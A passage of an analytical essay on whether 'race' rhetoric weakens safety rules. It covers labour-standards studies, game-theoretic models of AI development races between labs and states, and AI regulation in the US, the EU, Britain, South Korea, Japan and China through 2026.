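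The effect is modest. If some event lowered every country's score by one point, the countries' responses to each other would lower it by roughly another 0.7 points in total, with each round of responses smaller than the last. On this estimate, governments do lower their scores in response to each other, but they stop well above the lowest possible score.

The economists found that countries followed each other in how well they upheld workers' rights, but much less consistently in what their laws said. Countries that had ratified the main international conventions on unions and bargaining tended to have better laws but worse practice. The published version, *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (2013), covers 135 countries and again finds a stronger effect in enforcement than in laws. Competition can therefore do damage that a comparison of written fencing rules would miss.

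The effect was also much stronger where protection was already poor. Among countries with below-median standards, a typical fall in standards elsewhere in the group lowered a country's score by 5.1%. Among those with better standards, it lowered only enforcement, by 0.8%. Japan and the United States in the 1980s were much more like the second group, so the study gives little reason to expect a steep decline in either country.

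The result depends on how Davies and Vadlamannati controlled for changes over time. They allowed for a steady worldwide decline in labour rights, but not for shocks specific to each year. When they added yearly shocks, the effect changed sign, and countries appeared to raise their standards when others cut theirs. They argue that this reversal is an artefact, because a country with strong standards always faces a weaker average among the others. The reversed effect was implausibly large, at almost six points for every point cut elsewhere, which supports their argument. But some of the 0.41 could still come from events that hit many countries at once, such as the end of the Cold War.

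The index also leaves out working conditions, including all rules on machines. Janz and Messerschmidt cite researchers who consider collective rights a poor stand-in for working conditions and think globalisation could improve one while harming the other. In preliminary work, Im and McLaren found no strong evidence that globalisation affected labour standards. In *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, they offer a reason why the effect might be hard to see. Trade makes countries richer, and richer countries want better protection, but as more countries join the world economy, standards can rise or fall depending on who the new competitors are.

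### How a strict market can raise standards elsewhere

Competition for customers can push standards up. The political scientist David Vogel described this in *Trading Up* (1995) and named it the California effect. American law let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and carmakers met them to avoid losing such a large market. Once they had paid for the engineering, they had less reason to resist the same limits elsewhere, and some stood to gain if competitors had to catch up. In 1990 Congress brought the national limits up to California's.

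The effect needs a market too big to ignore and a rule about the product itself. California can refuse a dirty car, but it cannot easily inspect the factory that made it. Some robot safety rules cover features built into the machine, such as an emergency stop or a force limit, so a strict buyer can require them in every robot it imports. Training, lockout and the pace of work depend on the employer who uses the robot, and no importing country checks them.

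AI models are products too, so regulators in a large market could require tests before anyone sells them there. Such tests would protect less against a disaster that happened while a company was still training a model or using it only internally.

### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

A country that loses a factory can compete for the next one. Many writers on AI worry instead about a race with a finish line, after which the winner's lead is permanent. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of such a race, which many later models extend or dispute. It works as follows:

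- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and µ with equal likelihood.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety levels make no difference.
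- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity.

A team with zero enmity does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The capability spread, µ, is how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 10, dropping every precaution gains a team one point, but teams often differ in skill by several points. If µ is 0.1, that one point outweighs any advantage in skill.

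Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Because all the teams are in the same position, they choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find that level, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

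The cost is extra risk. The team wins 1/*n* of the time, and its AI now fails slightly more often, so it loses ε/*n*.

The benefit of the cut is a better chance of winning. With two teams, the cut turns a loss into a win whenever the rival was ahead by less than ε, which has a probability of about ε/µ. The probability is the same with more teams. Winning is worth *s* to the team on average and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The benefit is therefore about ε*se*/µ.

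Teams stop cutting when the cost equals the benefit, that is, when 1/*n* = *se*/µ. Rearranging gives

*s* = µ / (*ne*)

or total safety if the formula gives more than 1. This matches the paper's result.

With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, the formula gives a safety level of 0.5, and neither team gains by deviating from it. At that level, each team wins half the time and succeeds in half of those cases, so it succeeds in 25% of races. If one team drops to 0.4 while the other stays at 0.5, it wins 59.5% of the time but succeeds in only 23.8% of races. If it rises to 0.6 instead, it wins 40.5% of the time and succeeds in 24.3% of races.

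The table gives the probability of disaster, 1 − *s*, for two and five teams.

| Teams | Enmity | µ = 0.5 | µ = 1 | µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 5 | 1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |

Halving the enmity between two teams can remove the risk altogether, but with five teams a large risk remains in most cases. Halving the number of teams has the same effect as halving enmity, because only the product of the two matters. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended building trust and merging projects. They thought little could be done about µ, which depends mostly on the technology, though researchers could favour approaches where recklessness brings little advantage.

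### Whether rivals should know each other's strength

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut precautions to compensate. If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader must cut its safety to its capability lead over the second team divided by enmity, because at any higher level the second team would gain by dropping its own precautions to overtake. With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is only 0.2.

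For two teams with full enmity and µ = 2, the paper's formulas give a disaster probability of 0% when neither team knows any capabilities, 33% when each knows only its own and 42% when each knows both. Without this information, both teams are already totally safe, so learning that it is strong cannot make a team safer, but learning that it is weak leads it to take risks. At lower enmity, full information can be safer than partial information. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, the three probabilities are 0%, 56% and 42%.

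This finding is fragile. When teams know only their own capability, the formula gives two teams with µ = 1 about a one-in-three chance of disaster even if they hardly mind losing, because their scores are so close that a tiny cut in safety is enough for one to overtake the other. This result seems to be a quirk of the mathematics rather than a forecast of how friendly governments would behave.

Later models give more support to openness. According to *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety, while one that learns it is far behind may give up. In that model, publicly known capabilities are usually less dangerous than privately known ones, except when a small lead almost decides the race.

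The ability to respond to a rival also matters. In *Racing to the Precipice* each team chooses once, so it can only use information to judge how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies switch between racing and pausing at any moment. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a steady rate. Once the leading company's capability passes the threshold, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the risk grows with the distance above the threshold.

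When this risk is low, both companies race. When it is high, perpetual racing is no longer stable, and the leader instead races to a certain distance above the threshold, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last. Companies can sustain restraint only if they can see that a rival has broken it. If a company can develop a model in secret before releasing it, it can build a larger lead before the other responds, so it gains more by breaking restraint.

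So knowing a rival's strength can lead to more risk-taking in a single decision, but it also lets rivals restrain each other over time. Fudenberg and Koh's version is closer to practice because governments and AI companies make many decisions over many years. It still assumes that a company can resume racing at full speed after a pause, which would be harder if its researchers had left.

### Race talk as a rise in enmity

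Competitiveness framing can be treated as a rise in enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' formula, although they did not discuss political language. Enmity is how much worse a rival's success is than one's own, divided by how much worse a disaster is than one's own success. Suppose officials value their own country's success at 10, a rival's at 5 and a disaster at 0. Their enmity is 5/10, or 0.5. If speeches about winning persuade them that a rival's success would be worth 0, enmity rises to 1. With two countries and µ = 1, the risk of disaster then rises from zero to 50%, although the technology has not changed.

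Fear of disaster, by contrast, lowers enmity. If officials still value a rival's success at 5 but come to see a disaster as −90, their enmity falls to 5/100, or 0.05. Even five teams would then choose total safety at µ = 1. Race talk should therefore do more harm when officials dismiss the dangers than when they describe AI as both a contest and a threat.

A weakness of this interpretation is that hostile speeches may only reflect enmity that already existed, in which case softer language would change nothing. The formula also assumes that all the teams are equally hostile, so it does not cover the case where only one country adopts the language of a race.

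*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also represents hostility between states as a number. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". In this model, any country that pauses to improve safety becomes less secure, so all of them cut safety to the minimum. But this measure of security leaves out the danger of losing control of AI, so the conclusion mostly follows from assuming that governments ignore that danger. They might ignore it, since Rendall and colleagues think that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

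### When fear of catastrophe stops a race

Models differ on whether the prospect of a worse catastrophe makes states more careful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose either to race towards superintelligence, accepting a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. The choice depends mainly on how bad a state thinks losing control would be, but also on the gap between the states, the winner's advantage and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

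Four situations can result. If both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause. If neither does, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat. The leader may also pause while the laggard tries to overtake it. A smaller prize for winning, or more doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, makes a pause easier to sustain. Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The model shows that a ban can be in a state's own interest, but not that it currently is, and the authors concede that the room for one seems limited.

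*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision to race. A nation that falls behind is doomed, so each nation prefers the slim chance of surviving as the winner. Companies and states can end up in a "suicide region", the paper's term for conditions where they race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off.

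The disagreement is about what a pause achieves. If a rival will cause the same disaster anyway, pausing gives up the prize without making anyone safer. If a pause lowers the total risk, or persuades the rival to slow down, then fear of disaster is a reason to pause. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes the second view, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Race talk could have the same effect, since a government that keeps announcing that it intends to win gives its rival little reason to expect restraint.

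*Strategic Preemption* also suggests a remedy that does not need the rival's consent. Making companies pay for the harm they cause makes it more expensive to deploy unsafe AI, and well-designed liability rules can deter it even when the harm is existential. Liability gave American robot makers a reason to care about safety after the Ford verdict in 1983. Liability would be harder to make work for a disaster that bankrupted the company or destroyed the courts.

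### Laggards and partial improvements in safety

Armstrong and colleagues imply that a close race is the most dangerous one, at least when teams know each other's capabilities. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, qualifies this with a model in which two rival states decide whether to deploy a risky technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits unless it catches up. But if they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it gambles on an unsafe version because that is its best chance. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

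In this model, speeches about falling behind, like those American politicians gave about Japan in the 1980s, are more worrying when the gap is small, because they could lead a country that is slightly behind to cut corners on safety. A country that is hopelessly behind may see no point in cutting corners, even if its leaders constantly talk about winning.

Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can fail to reduce the risk. Suppose that a state holds back its most powerful system because it has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and uses a weaker one with a 2% chance. Researchers then reduce the danger of the powerful system to 10%, and the state decides it is worth using. The risk has risen from 2% to 10%. If the researchers had reduced the danger to 1%, the risk would have fallen. Partial progress on safety can therefore increase the risk when states have been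 holding back their most dangerous systems, but not when they are already using them.

Rivals can sometimes avoid a race by agreement. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a deal in which the rival that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If the rewards of being first are high, such a deal works only when the leader's advantage is neither too large nor too small.

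### When regulation helps

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, ask when a regulator should step in. In their model, teams race through a fixed number of steps. A team that ignores safety moves *s* times faster and avoids the cost of precautions, but risks a setback that wipes out its gains. Teams tend to copy those that are doing well.

The results depend on how soon the race will end. In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than anything a team earns along the way. Two careless teams reach the prize *s* times faster than two careful ones, but each loses everything with probability *p*. Being careful is better for everyone when *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or equivalently when *p* is more than 1 − 1/*s*. If carelessness makes a team 1.5 times faster, being careful is better for everyone when the risk of losing everything is above 33%.

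Careful behaviour spreads only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78% in this example, because a careful team that meets a careless one loses the prize. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off if all the teams were careful, but they copy the careless winners instead, so regulation helps. Above 78% the teams are careful without it, and below 33% it only slows them down, because taking the risk is better on average. The range in which regulation helps is wider when more teams are in the race.

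In a long race, income along the way matters more, so a regulator has much more influence if it can catch careless teams and make them forfeit some of that income. Teams can even be too careful, and Han and colleagues think governments should then encourage risk-taking. How politicians describe the race could therefore affect which rules seem sensible. A government that believes superintelligence is two years away will see less value in ordinary inspections than one that expects decades of competition. Han and colleagues suggest that rhetoric could strongly influence the race, but they do not include it in their model.

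Their measure of social welfare includes only the teams. By that measure, accepting a 30% chance of disaster to work 1.5 times faster is worthwhile innovation. They also considered disasters that harm the other racers, and in a short race the result was the same. But neither version includes factory workers or the public, who would share the harm without competing for the prize. Including them would widen the range in which regulation helps.

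### The number of companies and the money they have

Governments can also influence the race by changing who is in it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more companies join, each puts a larger share into speed, so a disaster becomes more likely.

Once the number of companies passes a certain threshold, all of them keep racing even though they expect to end up worse off. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that they do so "because other firms are racing." A company that drops out would still suffer from a rival's disaster, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some AI executives call for regulation while investing billions. A common rule would relieve pressure that none of them can escape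 alone.

The number of companies also determines whether limiting their resources reduces the risk of disaster. More money or computing power always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, and in a crowded race it also makes disaster more likely. With only a few companies, extra resources can lower the risk because each company can put more into safety, so a limit on computing power could raise the risk in a concentrated industry. The economists see merit in combining fewer competitors with more support for each, and in a cautious public AI project that encourages private companies to slow down.

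*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies competing to get from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing companies take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance is 53% with two companies and 81% with four. If one rule held three companies to the pace that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%.

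These figures illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusted the strength of competition until the model produced the assumed speed. The gap between racing and coordination is more informative, since it is large even when he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe.

Gan also tests a requirement that all the companies devote more of their computing power to safety. Raising the share from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, because the companies respond by racing faster. Like the partial improvements in Stafford and colleagues' model, a safety requirement that doesn't limit speed loses some of its benefit, though it still helps a great deal.

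The two papers differ on how rivals respond when one company slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down too if the company convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, when three companies compete and one slows down a little, the others slow down only if the prize for winning is more than three times what each company would be worth without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. A larger slowdown does lead rivals to slow down, but only part of the way.

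All these models may exaggerate the race. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that most of them assume the winner takes everything, although several advanced AI systems could coexist and companies could share safety tests. Gan's model is a more realistic middle case, in which the winner gets a large prize but the losers keep some value.

### What the models assume about governments

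The models mostly describe racers, and governments appear in them as racers, as regulators or not at all.

| Model | What the government does | Where this fails in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Nothing, unless a government is itself a team | Governments can require precautions from every domestic team at once |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Nothing, as companies restrain each other while safety research advances steadily | Safety research needs money and staff, which a race can take away |
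| Stafford and colleagues | Each state decides as a single actor when to deploy | Ministries disagree, and private companies often decide first |
| Roussel and colleagues | Each state races or pauses completely | Governments usually choose partial measures, such as tests and reports |
| Han and colleagues | A regulator knows how risky and how fast the race is | Nobody can reliably estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened |
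| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | It can limit the number of companies and run a cautious project | A government that wants to win may run its project for speed, and cannot merge foreign companies |
| Gan | It can impose one pace on every company | It must be able to check computing power, and foreign companies are outside its reach |

None of the race models includes a legislature that drafts a safety rule and then drops it because a rival might benefit. The models show why racers neglect safety, which is a reason to want safety rules. Competition would crowd out those rules only if the government also took on the racers' point of view. Treating a state as a team assumes that it does, but a government can be divided. Japan's Labour Ministry issued safety rules while the rest of the government promoted robots.

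The models also assume that a careless racer can suffer from its own carelessness, which is plausible for an AI catastrophe but much less so for a factory accident. When a robot crushes a worker, the country's position in the race hardly changes, so a government that cared only about winning would have little reason to prevent it. Workers are still protected in this framework because a country gains so little by neglecting them. Fences and training are cheap, as Japan's rules showed, so µ is large and skill decides the race. Rules that slow every machine or every worker cost more, and the models suggest that competition would threaten those rules first.

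## AI rules under the language of a race, 2017 to spring 2026

If competition threatens expensive safety rules before cheap ones, that pattern should appear in AI policy. The AI rules governments have considered vary widely in cost, from labels on generated pictures to tests that could delay a product. Politicians were calling AI a race before they drafted most of these rules.

When American officials began to fear losing the AI race to China in 2017, there were hardly any AI rules to remove, and companies used the fear for other purposes. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that year that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg prepared to tell the Senate that breaking up Facebook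 would strengthen Chinese companies.

In October 2022, fear of China also led President Biden's administration to limit exports of advanced chips to slow Chinese AI. Export controls do not make anyone build AI more carefully, so they are not safety constraints. Senior officials in the same administration turned every background conversation with Axios reporters back to China, but this focus on competition did not stop the administration from issuing the first American order that made AI companies report their safety tests.

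### The American order of 2023 and its revocation

Biden signed that order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. Companies that trained the most powerful models had to tell the government about them and share the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to make this reporting routine and extend it to large computing clusters (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*). The duty was light, since a company had to report its tests but did not have to pass them or wait for permission.

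The bureau had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. According to CIO Dive, he considered the reporting requirement too burdensome and harmful to innovation. Three days later he signed a replacement, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told officials to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that policy.

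The dates suggest that Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order was not a case of crowding out, though it looks like one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the revoking document as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders, including some on subjects as far from AI as immigration. The Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas.

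The argument about China came after the revocation. On 27 January David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote that R1, a strong new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order. Sacks said the order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. The Republican Party had announced the decision the previous summer, and DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the revocation, so R1 cannot have prompted it. Hostility to Biden's policies was probably enough to cause the decision, though rivalry with China helped to justify it.

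### California's two bills

California tried to require more. Its bill SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Developers would have had to test these models for safety, submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm (Los Angeles Times, 2024, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*). The state Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, supported it (JURIST, 2024, *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth*).

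Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Its opponents had warned that it would help China take the lead, but Newsom did not mention China in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He objected that the bill regulated models based on their cost and computing power. It would not cover smaller models that were equally dangerous, which could give the public a "false sense of security", and it would apply strict standards to large models even for basic tasks. He also worried about curtailing innovation, and he opened by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

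A governor has good reason to present a veto as a technical matter, especially after intense lobbying, so what Newsom did next is better evidence than his stated reasons. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the kind of threshold Newsom had criticised, but it imposes lighter duties. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. It does not require a shutdown switch, and it replaced liability for harm with fines of up to $1 million for breaking its requirements.

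Talk of a race with China was at least as loud in 2025 as in 2024. If it had decided Newsom's veto of the first bill, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. The race may still have affected SB 53 indirectly, since Wiener wrote it after a stronger bill failed against opponents who had used the China argument. The two bills therefore count as one rule that failed and one that passed and was cheaper to comply with.

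In March 2025, Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill that would have regulated AI used for important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, quotes him as saying the bill placed "an especially onerous burden on smaller firms and startups", an ordinary objection to cost that he could have made about any industry.

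### Washington against the states

In May 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Supporters said a patchwork of state laws was making it harder for American companies to compete with China. Senators later softened the ban by making it only a condition for receiving federal subsidies.

On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, describe a revolt within Trump's party. A majority of Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had written to Congress against the ban, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. Opponents talked mostly about children and about performers whose voices AI can imitate. One letter came from a mother who is suing a chatbot company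 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son.

The margin exaggerates the defeat, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it after his compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn collapsed. The compromise would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and artists' voices, and Cruz thought it could easily have passed. He kept using the language of the race, naming China first among those who "hated the moratorium". His opponents used it too. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell said the vote would help Congress write a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership". Still, concern for children outweighed the China argument, which the committee's chairman and much of the industry had backed.

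Three weeks later, the White House's plan for winning the race, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules before awarding AI-related funds. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Action Plan Proposes Defunding States With Regulations* (2025) interpreted this as a threat to states that regulate, and a legal analysis in Just Security accused the White House of wanting a "regulatory vacuum" in the states. But the plan also said that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. It asked every agency to look for rules that needlessly hindered AI, basing that request on Trump's January 2025 deregulation order, which applies to all industries.

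The plan also contains a good deal of safety policy. The White House wanted research into how AI models work and how to control them, and wanted the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Institutions with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and check their customers, to make it harder to order the ingredients of a dangerous virus. Officials wanted to enforce this instead of "relying on voluntary attestation". The plan for winning a race thus included a new safety rule with enforcement, but the rule applied to laboratories, while AI developers would take part in evaluations as partners.

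The officials listed a lack of clear governance and risk standards among the reasons large American organisations were slow to adopt AI. If they were right, some rules would help the country compete.

On 11 December 2025 Trump went further with the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies could win only without cumbersome regulation. He gave the Justice Department 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to name the most onerous ones, and states on its list could lose some of their broadband funding. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law that would override conflicting state rules but leave child safety laws alone. That exemption removed the objection that had contributed most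 to the defeat of the Senate's ban.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Only Congress or a court could set one aside, and Congress had passed no national standard by spring 2026. SB 53 took effect on 1 January as planned.

There is a serious case for a single national standard that does not depend on competition with China. A start-up cannot easily follow 50 sets of rules, as Altman told senators, and one large state can end up regulating the whole country. Brice writes that SB 1047 would have set a de facto national standard, although only Californians elect California's legislature. In the order, Trump made three specific complaints about state laws, none of which involves a foreign rival: the patchwork of different rules, requirements that he believed would make models biased, and regulation beyond a state's own borders.

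But the case for one standard doesn't justify having none. The race was used to justify not waiting for a federal rule, and both the Senate's ban and Trump's order would have acted against state laws before one replaced them. In the meantime, the public would have had less protection.

### The European Union delays its high-risk rules

The EU had gone further than any American state. Its AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, introduces duties in stages. The broadest duties apply to "high-risk" AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Companies must assess the risks of these systems, document how they work and make sure a person can oversee them.

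Talk of competitiveness soon followed. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, published a report warning that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. That November the EU's leaders called for a "simplification revolution" to reduce the burden on businesses.

The first AI proposal the EU dropped was the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris the same day that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, but officials must have prepared the withdrawal earlier. The directive had been stalled since 2022, so the competitiveness agenda probably ended a proposal that was already failing. Victims still had another route,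 because the EU had updated its general law on defective products in 2024 to cover software.

In July 2025 dozens of European chief executives asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission refused, and duties for the makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began on schedule that August. Makers of the most capable models must, among other things, assess and reduce the most serious risks those models pose. On 19 November, however, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

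The European Parliament approved the delay on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. National governments approved it on 29 June. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. AI built into products such as toys and lifts has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

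Governments presented the change as a step towards "a more competitive European Union", in the words of the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. There was also a practical reason for it, because the detailed technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay was partly meant to give companies access to standards and guidance before the duties began. Enforcing the law before companies knew how to follow it would have protected few people. But the legislators chose fixed dates, when a purely technical delay could have ended once the standards were finished.

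The law also made some rules stricter. It bans AI systems that make nude images of real people without their consent, after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company. It also gives companies less time to start labelling AI-generated content than the Commission had proposed.

The AI Act no longer applies directly to products under the EU's machinery regulation, including factory robots. Instead, the Commission can add safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules. This avoids checking the same robot under two laws. But until the Commission adds them, a factory robot with high-risk AI has to meet only the machinery regulation, which does require an outside check of safety components that change their own behaviour.

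### Britain, South Korea and Japan

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks rather than bias and freedom of speech. The new name suited a government trying to attract investment. The change removed no binding rules, because the institute had never been able to compel companies to do anything. The institute kept the work that matters most for preventing a catastrophe, including testing frontier models.

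The delay of Britain's planned AI bill is a better candidate for crowding out. Abiri says policymakers feared prescriptive rules would scare off investors. But the headline of the Guardian article he cites mentions plans for a more "comprehensive" bill, so ministers may have delayed partly to prepare a broader one.

South Korea wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers, but it still passed a binding AI law, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must label generated content and take extra care with AI in sensitive fields such as health, and the developers of the largest models must assess their risks. The highest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. A large company could ignore a fine that small, so the law is better evidence that the country is willing to write rules than that it is willing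 to enforce them.

Japan's AI law of May 2025 contains no penalties. The government can investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but the law's main purpose is to promote AI. Japan regulated robots in 1983, when it led the world in them, but chose voluntary measures for AI, where it is behind. That fits the idea that countries feel able to regulate a technology only when they lead in it. But South Korea does not lead in AI either, and it passed binding rules. Also, Japan's Labour Ministry could point in 1983 to workers whom robots had killed, and nobody in Japan had comparable evidence against AI.

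### China as a test

China's leaders use the language of a contest as freely as American politicians do. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 to seize the high ground in core AI technologies. Such talk has not prevented regulation in China. It has had binding AI rules since 2022, when its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect, and measures on generative AI followed in 2023.

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must file its algorithm and pass a security assessment before launch. Abiri reports that Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, had to hold back its chatbot for about six months, but that most leading Chinese models got through within weeks once the paperwork was standardised. By March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services.

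The rules mainly protect the Communist Party's control over information through censorship. They also protect ordinary users to some extent, with provisions on personal data, discrimination and children's overuse of chatbots. They do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. The 2023 measures also do not require developers to test whether a model could help somebody build a weapon, or whether people might lose control of it.

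The contest did not stop the Chinese government from imposing costly rules where its own power was at stake. The government dropped blanket licensing but kept censorship. According to Abiri, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that this leniency was strategic and gives Chinese companies a short-term advantage.

Some researchers doubt that China is in the race that Americans describe. Transformer points out that the Chinese government's main AI strategy does not mention artificial general intelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. This makes China's rules a more telling test of how competition affects regulation, because they slow the launch of new services, which is where China is competing.

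American race talk may also weaken the case for safety in China. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for guardrails. This is only one remark, but it describes how each country's framing could reinforce the other's.

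### Abiri's three premises

Abiri accepts the idea of a race for the sake of argument, and says a country gains security by giving up safety rules only if three things are true. A burst of speed must produce a lasting lead, the rules must slow development enough to matter, and arriving first must add more security than careless development takes away. He thinks all three are false.

His best evidence is against a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing power and almost twelve times its private investment in AI. Ideas spread through published models and researchers who change jobs, and falling costs help those catching up.

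Some of his figures overstate the convergence. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year, but the best models were close to the top of the scale, where any gap has to shrink. By late 2026 the best openly available Chinese models were still some months behind the strongest American ones. A lead of months is short, as he says, but it would matter much more if AI began to speed up its own development. He concedes that a lead's importance depends entirely on what a country can do with the time.

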